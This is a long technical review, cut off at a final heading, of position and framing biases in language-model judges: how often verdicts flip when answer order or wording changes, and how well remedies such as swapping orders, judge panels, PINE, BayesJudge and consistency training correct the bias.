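The two versions of the question about the tenant's deposit are worded differently, so the model starts from different tokens, and the causal mask can't explain why it answers "yes" to both. Nothing in the model's design requires it to represent equivalent questions in the same way. It has to learn from training that they are equivalent, and it can learn this well for some wordings and badly for others.

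The tendency to answer "no" that Cheung and colleagues found in most of their models can explain some of these contradictions. It is the same kind of bias as a preference for the label "A". But it can't explain why a model's answer changes between "the settlement returns $600" and "the settlement costs $400" when both prompts ask whether to accept, because "yes" means the same thing in both.

Researchers have studied the internal effect of added cues more closely. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven judges score single answers from 1 to 10, with and without cues such as a named source or the opinion of other reviewers. A note that 87% of reviewers had found an answer unhelpful lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores by an average of 1.56 points. A note that 92% had found it helpful also lowered its scores, by about half a point, so the model wasn't simply following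 the majority.

In three open models, including this one, Xu and colleagues compared the internal values with and without each cue, using cases where the cue had changed the score by at least two points. The difference gave a direction for each type of cue, a pattern they could add to or subtract from the model's internal values. For the three negative cues they tested this way, adding the pattern when the answer had no cue reproduced the biased scoring, and subtracting it when the cue was present largely restored the original scores. Random changes of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect.

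Using the pattern for one cue in place of another had less than half the effect of using the correct pattern, but still about three to four times the effect of using a random one. The cues therefore seem to rely on partly shared and partly separate mechanisms.

These cues mostly add information to a question rather than reword it equivalently. Xu and colleagues don't claim that a cue affects the score only through their patterns. The same method could test true framing effects. Researchers would give a judge many pairs of equivalent questions, look for a consistent internal difference in the cases where the verdict changes, and see whether removing that difference makes the verdicts agree.

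## Are order effects confined to close cases, and do stronger models escape them?

Order effects are much more common when two answers are close in quality, but they also occur on pairs that people consider clearly different. Some verdicts change with the order because the judge has no preference, and others because the order overrides a weak preference. Larger models are usually more consistent than smaller ones. More reasoning makes some judges more consistent and others less.

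### The case that flips are harmless

Suppose a judge finds two answers equally good but isn't allowed to declare a tie. Picking whichever came first seems no worse than tossing a coin. Its verdict will change when the answers are swapped, but neither verdict is wrong. On this view, a high flip rate mostly shows that many of the pairs were close, and a developer who rejects the judge because of it may be discarding a good one.

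*Utility Engineering* (2025) proposes that when a prompt makes models choose between two outcomes by answering with one letter or the other, always picking "A" is a strategy they have learned for expressing indifference. Averaging over both orders turns such a pair into a 50–50 split, which correctly records indifference.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, make a stronger case about judges that rank texts. They use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a strength and sets the chance that one text beats another at 1/(1 + *e*^(−Δ)), where Δ is the difference in strength. When the difference is 0.1, the stronger text should win only 52.5% of the time, so a win for the weaker one is little evidence of a mistake by the judge. It is strong evidence when the difference is 3, because the stronger text should then win 95% of the time.

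Brocai and Becker also simulated judges that all agreed with people on 60% of pairs. Judges whose disagreements fell mostly on distant pairs produced much less accurate rankings than those whose disagreements were spread evenly. A single agreement or flip rate doesn't show which kind of judge produced it.

The argument would fail if order also changes judges' verdicts on pairs that aren't close, if judges have a preference that the order overrides, or if someone is worse off even when the judge is indifferent.

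### Uncertain judges flip more

*Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* (Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino, 2025) tested five models on questions of increasing difficulty. In the easiest version, the models had a passage containing the answer and chose between the right answer and a plausible wrong one. The next version left out the passage. In the hardest version, neither answer had anything to do with the question.

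They also used two collections of human preferences. One contains pairs of answers to open-ended questions, which people had rated. The other has 807 pairs of arguments from a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and reward replies that change their mind. Each pair consists of a rewarded reply and the most similar unrewarded one from the same discussion.

The accuracy figures for each order give a minimum flip rate. If a model picks the right answer 80% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, its choice must have changed on at least 30% of pairs.

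| Material | Minimum flip rate, average of five models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with the passage | 3% | 1% to 9% |
| The same questions without the passage | 15% | 3% to 37% |
| Two irrelevant answers | 35% | 18% to 54% |
| Rated answers to open-ended questions | 25% | 5% to 47% |
| Reddit arguments | 46% | 30% to 64% |

When the passage was removed, some of the changes were to or from an unusable reply. For example, 27% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies were unusable with the wrong answer first, compared with 7% with the right answer first. The true flip rates could also be much higher than these minimums, because answers corrected by a swap offset answers it makes wrong. Labruna and colleagues write that the bias grows exponentially with uncertainty, but three levels of difficulty are too few to show that the growth is exponential.

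All five models favored whichever Reddit reply came second. Phi-4 14B picked the rewarded reply 82.0% of the time when it came second and 17.8% when it came first. Averaged over both orders, Phi-4 did no better than guessing, and the best of the five models was right only 62% of the time. The models had to judge which reply was more persuasive without seeing the original post, which contained the opinion the replies were meant to change.

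These results fit the indecision explanation, but the preferred position varied. Four of the five models favored the first answer to the open-ended questions. Labruna and colleagues suggest that stronger arguments often come later in online discussions, as rebuttals, and that models may have learned to expect this. The prompt was worded differently for each collection, which could have contributed to the variation.

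Removing the passage didn't bring the other answer any closer in quality to the right one, but it gave the models less information to judge by. A case can therefore be close for the judge even when one answer is clearly better.

### Close pairs and distant pairs

Brocai and Becker tested six judges on texts that people had already graded: 200 school reading texts that teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and 200 student essays with scores from 1 to 6. The judges had to pick the easier text or the better essay in both orders. These are their flip rates on roughly the closest and most distant quarters of pairs, according to the human grades:

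| Judge | Reading texts, closest | Reading texts, most distant | Essays, closest | Essays, most distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 28% | 10% | 26% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 34% | 4% | 38% | 16% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 30% | 8% | 35% | 6% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 27% | 3% | 23% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 91% | 54% | 81% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 43% | 4% | 22% | 5% |

Every judge flipped much less often on distant pairs, but all still flipped on some of them. About half of GPT-5.4 mini's flips on the reading texts were in the middle two quarters of pairs by distance, with about 43% in the closest quarter and 5% in the most distant. Some of the GPT models' flips may be random variation between runs, because OpenAI doesn't allow fully repeatable output for them.

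Brocai and Becker attribute the flips on distant pairs to judges barely distinguishing items that people find very different. That may be right, but if every flip counts as evidence that the pair was close for the judge, no result could show that order had overridden a preference.

They have better evidence that flips on close pairs do little to reduce a ranking's accuracy. How well a judge's ranking matched the human one correlated strongly with its consistency on distant pairs (0.90) but only weakly with its consistency on close pairs (0.25). Gemma 3 4B flipped on 78% of all pairs of reading texts, yet its ranking was about as accurate as that of GPT-5.4 nano, which flipped on 22%. The correlations come from only six judges, each counted once per collection. They also apply to rankings, where each text's position depends on many comparisons, and not to a single verdict on two parties.

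Brocai and Becker looked at groups of three texts, counting a flipped pair as a tie. The share of groups with contradictory results also correlated strongly with the flip rate (0.93). Cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, made up 0.0% of groups for every judge. In nearly all the contradictions, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A and C didn't tie. Because those ties were flips, the method itself largely produces the correlation. Such results can also be reasonable, since two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

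Shi and colleagues likewise found that judges were more consistent when one model's answers were clearly better, although there were many exceptions. They measured the quality gap by how far a model's win rate was from 50%, using the judges' own verdicts and counting each flip as half a win. A judge that flips on 60% of questions can therefore give a win rate of at most 70%, however good the answers are, so some link between flips and the measured gap is inevitable. Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem by varying which models wrote the answers, and they found that GPT-4 was far more consistent when one model was much weaker than the other.

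A large quality gap between two models can also hide verdicts that change with answer order. Ayyagari had two judges compare a stronger model with a weaker one on 80 items, and the same model won overall in all ten runs of both orders. Ayyagari concludes that this rules out position bias for this pair, while cautioning that a consistent quality preference might conceal it on close items. But suppose a judge always prefers the stronger model's answer on 60 of 100 items, always prefers the weaker one's on 10, and picks the first answer on the other 30. The stronger model wins 90 to 10 when its answers come first and 60 to 40 when they come second, so it wins both times even though 30% of the verdicts change.

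### Does the judge have a preference?

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, tried to distinguish cases where order breaks a tie from cases where it overrides a preference. They used résumés at four levels of quality for four jobs, including nurse and journalist. At each level, they chose pairs in which the model didn't consistently prefer either résumé, then asked it to name the stronger candidate without explaining its choice.

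| Quality of both résumés | GPT-4o mini chose the first | Claude 3 Haiku chose the first | Llama 3 8B chose the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 100% | 63% | 82% |
| Good | 23% | 11% | 83% |
| Mediocre | 3% | 1% | 8% |
| Weak | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All three models favored the first candidate when both were excellent and the second when both were weak. On an equal mix of the best and weakest pairs, GPT-4o mini would pick the first candidate 50% of the time and look unbiased, even though position decided almost every choice.

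Yin and colleagues suggest that models may compare each option with an internal standard, which would help an early option that exceeds the standard and hurt one that falls short. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain the results with three résumés, where GPT-4o mini chose the middle one 82% to 92% of the time at the three lower levels of quality. That is the opposite of what the U-shaped influence described earlier would suggest.

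The same shift appeared when models chose between two paint colors for a child's room. Claude 4 Sonnet, a newer and larger model, picked the first color 91% of the time when both colors were ideal and 2% when both were harsh.

Yin and colleagues compared choices at temperatures of zero and one to find out whether the models were indifferent between the options. At zero, a model that slightly prefers one option can still pick the same position every time. Suppose it scores option X at 5.0 and option Y at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. X wins 5.2 to 5.1 when it comes first, and Y wins 5.3 to 5.0 when the order is reversed, so the model appears indifferent even though it prefers Y.

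A higher temperature adds randomness, which can reveal the preference. If the first option's value varies uniformly by up to 0.4 in either direction, X wins 62.5% of the time when it comes first, and Y wins 87.5% of the time when Y comes first. Across both orders, Y wins 62.5% of the time. Yin and colleagues call a preference fragile if it shows up only in this way. They treat the model as indifferent if each option wins half the time.

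The study tested 12 pairs of colors and 12 pairs of résumés, with 600 choices per pair. The models had a significant preference in eight color pairs and five résumé pairs, whereas about one would be expected by chance across all 24. At temperature zero, the models picked the same position at least 98% of the time for every color pair. In the eight pairs with a significant preference, they therefore chose the less preferred color about half the time, which is about a third of all color choices. The same calculation gives about a fifth for résumés, but only if position determined those choices as strongly.

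These shares don't apply to ordinary judging, because Yin and colleagues deliberately selected pairs on which order mattered. The preferences were weak, with the preferred option winning 54% to 66% of the time. For one color pair, across both orders, GPT-4o mini chose the first color 89% of the time and its preferred color only 56% of the time. The models answered with the color's name, so some of these preferences may have been for a familiar word rather than for the color. The experiment shows only that order can override a slight preference.

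*Utility Engineering* attributes order effects to indifference, and supports this by comparing how well models' choices can be predicted with and without averaging over both orders. But averaging also cancels any bias toward one position that was hiding a preference, so better predictions after averaging don't show that the model was indifferent.

Some of the earlier results are even harder to explain as tie-breaking. Qwen3-8B gave its opposite, near-certain answers about exercise and cholesterol to yes-or-no questions, so it could not have been defaulting to the option in a particular position. When models identified the flawed research in only one order, their explanations usually named the actual flaw, so they had a reason for their choice.

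### Who loses when position breaks a tie

Order effects can cause harm even when a model is truly indifferent between two options, because a preference for the first position gives both the same chance only if the order is random. If an employer used GPT-4o mini to compare excellent applicants in alphabetical order, Adams would beat Young almost every time their résumés were equally good.

A judge can also be undecided about a pair that has a right answer. *Will the Judge Flip?* tested four judges on JudgeBench, a benchmark that records which answer in each pair is better. The judges' verdicts in one order matched the benchmark on 60% to 69% of the pairs where they didn't flip, and on 47% to 51% of those where they did. A judge that flips is right in one order and wrong in the other, so rates near 50% only mean that neither order produced clearly more accurate verdicts. But if the benchmark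 is correct, position gave the win to the worse answer in about half of the flipped pairs.

### Larger and newer judges

Within a model family, larger judges usually flip less. In Shi and colleagues' study, the flip rates on MT-Bench were 43% for Claude 3 Haiku, 41% for the larger Sonnet and 30% for Opus, the largest. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 flipped on 31% of pairs, and the 405-billion-parameter version on 23%. However, the newer Llama 3.3 flipped on only 20% with 70 billion parameters, so size isn't the only factor. Newer models didn't always flip less, either. GPT-4 flipped on 18% of pairs, while its successors GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o flipped on 25% and 24%.

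Brocai and Becker similarly found that the larger model had a lower overall flip rate in five of six comparisons. The exception was GPT-5.4 on student essays, where mini flipped on 27% of pairs and the smaller nano on 21%. On reading texts, mini flipped more often than nano on the closest pairs and less often on the most distant ones, and mini also ranked the texts more accurately. This fits the indecision explanation, which predicts that a better judge will still be undecided on near-ties but make fewer mistakes when the difference is clear.

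*Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports lower position bias for reasoning and frontier models than for small or cheap ones. On MT-Bench, the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the first response was 0.2 percentage points from 50%, compared with 12.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Leaving ties aside, Flash must have changed its verdict when the order was swapped on at least 25% of pairs, and Qwen on at least 38%. Gemini 2.5 Pro may still have changed its verdict often, if it favored the first response in some pairs and the second in about as many others.

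The most optimistic result comes from *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), which concludes that position bias "has almost disappeared" from language-model judges released in 2026. None of the 2026 judges it tested had a position bias above the study's threshold, but eight of the typed decision models, which return a choice without writing any text, did. Even Jev, one of the least biased of these, had a larger position bias than any of the 2026 language models.

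The study also found that some prompts were much more likely than others to produce flips. Across all its bias tests, not just those for position, differences between prompts accounted for about 40% of the variation in flips. Prompts that produced flips in the decision models also tended to produce them in the 2026 language models. This supports the idea that much of the instability comes from the cases and not only from the judges.

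Other results from 2026 are hard to reconcile with this optimism. Half of the models in Mazur's benchmark flipped on more than 41% of story pairs, and GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and the other judges of chatbot advertisements changed their answers in nearly a third of comparisons. *BayesJudge* also found a much stronger bias in Claude Haiku 4.5 than in the older GPT-4o mini. The material may explain some of the disagreement, because Mazur's stories and the chatbot replies differed only slightly. Recent judges might be reliable when the difference is noticeable and still depend on order when there is almost none. Researchers could test this by giving the same judges pairs with small, medium and large differences and running each order many times. Results for models released since July 2026 are still scarce.

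### More reasoning

If flips come from failing to notice differences, judges that reason for longer should flip less. In Mazur's June 2026 data, two of these three models did:

| Judge | Flip rate with less reasoning | Flip rate with more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 64.8% | 39.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.1% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.4% | 66.3% |

With 193 pairs, only Grok's improvement is clearly too large to be due to chance. Tie rates also differed, especially for Claude Opus 4.6, so a change in the flip rate may not mean a judge got better or worse at telling the stories apart.

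Other studies don't show a steady benefit from more reasoning either. In Suttle and Lillis's study of legal disputes, more reasoning was associated with a higher flip rate more often than with a lower one, and Qwen3-32B flipped more often on both long stories and clinical reviews when thinking was enabled. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* measured how strongly OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B favored scores in particular positions in a scoring guide when it rated stories. The bias statistic fell from 151 at low reasoning effort to 43 at medium effort, then rose to 58 at high effort.

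More reasoning made GPT-5.4 more consistent on the questions about people standing in a line, but two lightly edited stories may have no meaningful difference. In that case, a longer explanation may only add reasons for a choice that the order has already influenced.

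## Which remedies work, and what do they leave uncorrected?

The most dependable remedy that works with any model is to show the judge each case in both orders and combine the results. This doubles the number of judgments, and it fully removes position bias only when an answer's position helps both answers equally. Telling a judge to ignore the order does little and can make the bias worse. People who run a model themselves can change how it processes the prompt so that its verdict is always the same in both orders, but that verdict can still be wrong. Remedies for framing effects are less developed, partly because a question can be worded in countless ways.

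### Instructions and labels

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, a post by Padolsey, an engineer at the Collective Intelligence Project, describes the organization's tests of this. Across eight models, judges chose "Response B" over "Response A" about 61% of the time. When the labels were "(A)" and "(B)", an instruction to avoid position biases raised the preference for the second option by more than 5 percentage points. The same instruction had different effects with other labels. In one setup that had been more balanced, judges given a debiasing prompt chose option A only 26.6% of the time. The judges may have overcorrected, but the tests don't show why the instruction backfired, and the post gives no margins of error.

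*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* tested several prompts on six open models that scored single texts from 1 to 5. The bias it studied was a preference for scores listed at particular positions in the scoring guide.

| Change to the prompt | Strength of the bias, compared with the standard prompt |
|---|---|
| Describe the scores in prose instead of a list | 121% |
| Ignore the order of the scores | 99% |
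| Look again after seeing the score from the usual order | 94% |
| Check the text step by step | 92% |
| Add worked reference points for both ends of the scale | 66% |

Only the reference points reduced the bias much, and they still left two thirds of it in place. They may have helped by giving the judge something other than the list to compare the text with.

Neutral labels are also free to use. In Padolsey's tests, replacing "A" and "B" with labels that suggest no order, such as "ID_123", reduced the bias by 4 to 7 percentage points, but a noticeable preference often remained. This is consistent with a bias that is partly toward the letter and partly toward the position.

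### Random order and both orders

Putting the answers in random order takes only one call to the model per pair and stops either side from benefiting systematically, but the individual verdicts still depend on order as much as before. If a judge would reverse its verdict on 40 of 100 pairs when the answers are swapped, chance decides those 40, and the results don't show which ones they are.

Running both orders identifies them. The usual rule is to keep a verdict if the two runs agree and declare a tie if they don't. Soumik (2026), in a paper that shares the title *Judging the Judges* with Shi and colleagues' study, compared this rule with eight other approaches on five judges. He measured how often each judge's verdict matched the human label on 400 pairs from MT-Bench. These are the improvements over a minimal prompt that were statistically significant when tested individually:

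| Remedy | Calls per pair | Judge | Gain in agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both orders, with ties for disagreement | 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.7 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, one order | 1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.3 |
| Reasoning, scoring criteria and both orders | 2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.5 |
| Reasoning, scoring criteria and both orders | 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.5 |
| Reasoning, scoring criteria and both orders | 2 | Llama 3.3 70B | 4.5 |

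Only the three largest gains remained significant after Soumik corrected for the number of comparisons. Much of Claude's improvement probably came from the reasoning, since Claude gained 7.3 points without any swapping. With the combined method, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people 71.0% of the time at about $0.001 per comparison, while Claude reached 69.5% at about $0.015. Switching to a cheaper judge can therefore save more than the second call costs.

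The gain from swapping alone is hard to interpret because some of the human labels were ties. A judge that declares more ties will match more of those labels, even if it is no better at telling answers apart. Where every pair has a better answer and a tie counts as a mistake, swapping can't raise accuracy above that of the first run, because it turns some right verdicts into ties and never corrects a wrong one. In that case, it only helps by showing which verdicts not to rely on.

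Soumik also concludes that position bias is now negligible, but he measured it with pairs of identical answers. Zheng and colleagues' judges passed that test too, yet they often changed their verdicts when the order of two similar answers was swapped.

### The arithmetic of swapping

A tie discards information about how strongly the judge preferred each answer. If the judge scores each answer, an experimenter can instead average the score margins from the two orders.

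Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 0.2 points and the judge adds 0.5 to whichever answer comes first. When A comes first, it leads by 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. When B comes first, A's margin is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so B wins. The verdicts differ, but the average margin is (0.7 − 0.3)/2 = 0.2, which is A's true lead.

Now suppose that coming first adds 0.5 to A but 1.1 to B.

| | Same bonus for both answers | Larger bonus for B |
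|---|---|---|
| A's true lead | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A's margin when A comes first | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| A's margin when B comes first | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| Average margin | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Result with ties for disagreement | Tie | Tie |
| Result with averaged margins | A wins | B wins |

In general, the average is A's true lead plus half the difference between the two bonuses, so counterbalancing removes only the part of the bias that is the same for both contents. In the second case, declaring a tie is safer because it avoids naming the wrong winner.

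The scores alone can't show the problem, because a judge that really preferred B by 0.1 and added 0.8 to whichever answer came first would produce the same two margins, 0.7 and −0.9.

Coming first could plausibly help some answers more than others. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o mini favored the first of two excellent résumés but the second of two weak ones. If coming first always helps better answers more, averaging over both orders exaggerates the real difference but still picks the right winner. It picks the wrong one only when the worse answer gets a large enough extra benefit from coming first.

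### Several judges

A panel of judges can correct mistakes that its members make independently. If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote is wrong only 10.4% of the time. Voting doesn't remove a bias that the judges share. All five models in Labruna and colleagues' study favored whichever Reddit argument came second, so a vote among them would have favored it too if they had all seen the arguments in the same order.

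Padolsey recommends choosing judges whose biases differ, because models with different names can still share biases. *CARE* (2026) warns that biases can compound when an evaluator combines several judges, and that correcting each judge separately may miss this. It instead proposes accounting for shared influences when combining the scores.

A simpler precaution, which requires no extra calls, is to show half of the judges one order and the other half the reverse. If position decides every judge's vote, the panel splits evenly and exposes the problem, whereas the same judges would have voted unanimously had they all seen the same order.

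### Scoring one answer at a time

Scoring each answer separately removes the effect of answer order, but the order of the scores in the scoring guide can still bias the judge. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, which first appeared in February 2026, tested this by putting each of the five scores in every position equally often, so an unbiased judge would have chosen each position 20% of the time. When rating summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the score listed first 11.5% of the time and the one listed last 31.4% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B instead favored the first position, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%.

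When a prompt asked for several ratings at once, such as coherence and fluency, moving a criterion also changed its score significantly in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion, by up to 0.80 points on the five-point scale. Padolsey found that judges scored clarity about 3.5% lower when they rated it last than when they rated it earlier.

These effects can change which answer ranks first. The researchers ranked four answers to each prompt twice, using scores from the usual scoring guide and then scores averaged over ten orders of the guide. The top answer differed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the material. Some of these changes may come from broken ties, because answers can easily get the same whole-number score in one order but rarely the same average over ten.

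Five scores can appear in 120 orders, too many to run for every text. The researchers used ten that put each score in each place twice. Ten random orders worked about as well in 10 of 12 comparisons. Averaging over ten orders improved agreement with human ratings. Three orders gave 70% of that improvement, and five gave 87%. Repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8%, so nearly all the benefit came from varying the order. The judges with the strongest biases benefited most.

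Five competing arguments in one prompt have 120 possible orders, but running a random sample of them is usually enough. If an argument's score varies between orders with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, its average has a standard error of 0.29 over three random orders and 0.16 over ten.

Rotating the list of five arguments takes only five runs and puts each argument in every position once, but argument B comes directly after argument A in four of those runs. If B looks good mainly because A is weak, rotation preserves most of that advantage. Random orders also vary the neighbors. Comparing the arguments in pairs avoids the issue but takes 20 calls, two for each of the ten pairs, so that each pair is seen in both orders.

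### Estimating a judge's bias

A developer can estimate how much position affects a judge and correct for it, instead of averaging each pair separately. *BayesJudge* gives each pair a preference term, θ, and each judge a position term, β. Ignoring ties, the log-odds in favor of answer A are 2θ + 2β when A comes first and 2θ − 2β when it comes second. So θ is a quarter of the sum of these two values, and β is a quarter of the first minus the second.

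Suppose a judge favors A by odds of 4:1 when A comes first and 1:1 when it comes second. The log odds are 1.39 and 0, so θ (the preference for A itself) and β (the effect of position) are both 0.69. The odds in favor of A would be 2:1 without the position effect, which doubles them when A comes first and halves them when it comes second. Testing only one order can't separate the two effects, because it gives only their sum or, if A comes second, their difference.

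Most judges return a verdict without odds, so *BayesJudge* estimates the position term β gradually from many swapped pairs. It also estimates how reliable each human rater is and how likely each pair is to be a tie. In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons, it estimated β at 0.01 for a judge built without a bias and 1.40 for one built to favor the first slot. A β of 1.40 turns even odds into about 16:1 in favor of the first slot.

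However, the simulated judge had a single fixed bias, as the method assumes. GPT-4o mini's choices between résumés don't fit that assumption, and a single position term would correct almost nothing on an equal mix of excellent and weak applicants. A developer could estimate separate terms for different kinds of material, but each term would need its own set of swapped pairs.

*BayesJudge* also gives an uncertainty estimate for each pair. On machine-written summaries, this estimate had a correlation of 0.40 with disagreement among eight human raters. It could help a developer choose which cases to send to a person, but the paper leaves testing that use to future work.

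### What bias-bounded evaluation guarantees

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) presents a method in which a developer chooses a tolerance, τ, and a failure probability, δ. The method mathematically guarantees that if someone alters one item in a fixed batch in a way that shouldn't matter, such as reformatting it, the probability that the batch's scores move by more than τ is at most δ.

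The method first measures how much the scores typically move under such changes, using the root mean square. This must be smaller than τ divided by the square root of 2/δ, where τ is the tolerance and δ is the failure probability. With a tolerance of 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%, the limit is 0.5/14.1, or about 0.035. If the scores move more than that, the method pulls all of them toward a central value until the movement is small enough. It then adds random noise.

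If the typical movement is 0.2, the method must shrink the differences between scores to less than 18% of their original size, so scores of 9 and 5 around a center of 7 become roughly 7.35 and 6.65. The guarantee comes from this shrinking, since the theorem holds for any amount of noise up to a maximum, even a tiny amount. The guarantee limits how far scores move, but shrinking them by a fixed factor leaves them in the same order. If reformatting an answer raised its score above a better answer's, it still scores higher after the correction, though by a smaller margin.

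The guarantee also depends on what the developer measures. It covers an unmeasured bias only if the effect is no larger than that of the measured ones, and it doesn't extend to a new batch. Feuer and colleagues don't claim that the scores are accurate. They tested four judges on a 500-question benchmark, and the corrected scores had correlations of 61% to 99% with the original rankings. The framework can treat a change of order as one of the alterations, but these experiments covered formatting and how well the overall scores followed from the scores on individual criteria.

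### Training on swapped pairs

Developers can also train a judge to give consistent verdicts. The simplest approach is to include each pair in the training data twice, once in each order. *J4R* (2025) points out that this doubles the data without showing the model that the two examples are the same pair. The paper instead trains the judge directly to be unaffected by order, and reports higher consistency and better accuracy.

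*J1* (2025) trains a judge with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces verdicts and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. Part of the training signal is a reward that the judge earns only if it picks the better answer in both orders. A judge that always picks the first answer is right half the time but never earns this reward, while one that picks at random each time earns it a quarter of the time. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) applies the same rule to testing and calls the result "consistent accuracy".

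*MJ1* (2026) adapts the idea to judges that work with images as well as text. For each training example, the model writes 32 judgments. The researchers then add a flipped copy of each one, swapping the answers and exchanging their names throughout the written analysis. If the judge keeps that analysis and only gives new scores, the reward can detect a bias in the scoring but not one that affected the analysis. *Tampered ML* found signs of bias in the analysis, because some models identified a flaw in only one of the two orders.

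Training adds no computation when the judge is in use, apart from any extra reasoning it has learned to do. But a reward for correct verdicts requires cases with known answers, and a split appeal has none. A reward for consistency alone could be applied to any case, but a judge could earn it by always choosing the longer argument.

### Changing attention inside the model

Position-invariant inference (PINE), the method that Wang and colleagues used to make verdicts identical in both orders, requires no training. It changes the two parts of a model that carry information about order, the causal mask and the position encoding. For a judge comparing two answers, it works as follows:

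1. The model lets each answer draw on the other, so neither has the advantage of being the only one written with the other in view. Within each answer, words can still draw only on earlier words, because otherwise the model would lose track of sentence structure.
2. It measures how relevant each answer is to the text being processed, using attention calculated without any position encoding. It averages over the length of the answer, since adding up the attention turned the position bias into a length bias in early tests.
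3. It assigns new positions. While the model processes an answer, that answer counts as the last one. While it processes the closing instruction or writes the verdict, the more relevant answer counts as the nearer one.
4. It repeats these steps in every layer and every attention head.

None of the steps uses the order in the prompt, so if a layer's input doesn't depend on that order, neither does its output. The first layer receives the same words in either order, so by induction the verdict is also the same.

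Wang and colleagues report gains of 8 to 10 percentage points in most cases on pairs that test reasoning, compared with putting the answers in random order. Five of the nine models gained at least 8 points. But a random order should score close to the average of the two fixed orders, and for several models the reported baseline is well below that:

| Model | Average of the two fixed orders | Reported random order | PINE |
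|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 73.2% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.1% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 76.0% | 66.8% | 76.7% |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 75.9% | 68.2% | 69.0% |
| Qwen 1.5 110B | 81.5% | 78.0% | 86.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 84.9% | 85.5% | 91.3% |

Across all nine models, PINE gains an average of 7.1 points over the reported random-order result and about 3.5 over the average of the fixed-order results. On the full benchmark, which also includes chat and safety, the reported changes range from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of 5.

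PINE takes about twice as long as a normal judgment, as does running both orders and combining the results, so comparing these two methods is more useful. With Llama 3 8B, PINE was right on 73.4% of reasoning pairs, compared with 69.0% for the combined orders. With Qwen 1.5 7B, the figures were 63.0% and 58.2%. On the full benchmark, PINE's advantage was less than one percentage point for both models.

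PINE only works for someone who can alter the model's calculations while it runs. Customers who buy access to a model over the internet can typically only send a prompt and receive text, so they can't change its attention. PINE also doesn't remove every bias related to presentation. If an answer is labeled "A", the label moves with the answer, and a judge that favors the letter will still favor that answer.

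### Remedies for framing effects

For framing effects, the equivalent of swapping the order is to ask the same question in several wordings, work out which outcome each answer supports, and combine the results. In the deposit dispute, a judge that answers "yes" to both questions has favored each side once, so a developer can treat the case as undecided.

When a majority vote combines answers to different wordings of a question, the wordings need to be balanced. With Purushothama and colleagues' nine questions about insurance, a model that always said "yes" or "A" would side with the policyholder every time, by five votes to four. If the number of wordings were even and "yes" favored each side equally often, the same model would produce a tie. This cancels a general tendency to say "yes" or "no", but other effects of wording can remain because no set can include every possible wording, whereas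 two answers can be presented in only two orders.

Lim and colleagues developed DeFrame to reduce framing effects within a single conversation. The model answers the question, then identifies whether the wording is positive or negative and writes the opposite version. It uses both versions to write a short guideline for answering fairly and consistently, then revises its first answer to follow that guideline. This takes four calls per question.

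On BBQ, the questions about social groups described earlier, DeFrame reduced the average gap between positive and negative wordings by 92% and the overall bias score by 93%. But a model that always answered "Unknown" would have no bias and no gap, because that is the correct answer to every question. DeFrame also reduced the gap in yes-or-no decisions about people, where other debiasing prompts sometimes widened it.

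Adding the parts of the method one at a time to Llama 3.1 8B shows that they don't help equally on every topic:

| Size of the gap between wordings | Disability | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 12.3 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Revise the first answer | 2.1 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| Also write a guideline | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Also consider the opposite wording (full DeFrame) | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

Revision alone removed most of the gap for disability and race but widened it for gender. The full method still left nearly two thirds of the original gender gap. Most of the tests used small models and only two wordings per question. The method also relies on the model to write an opposite version that keeps the meaning.

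Training can reduce some inconsistencies between a judge's answers to the same question asked in different ways. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) studied judges that decide whether a text breaks any rule in a set. A judge contradicts itself if it finds no violation when asked about the whole set but finds one when asked about each rule separately. Training lowered the inconsistency rate from 70.9% to 37.5% on cases the judge hadn't seen. The training taught the judge to match its own earlier verdicts on the separate rules, so any mistakes in those verdicts could carry over to its verdict on the whole set.

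## What do these effects mean for rankings, training and AI adjudication?

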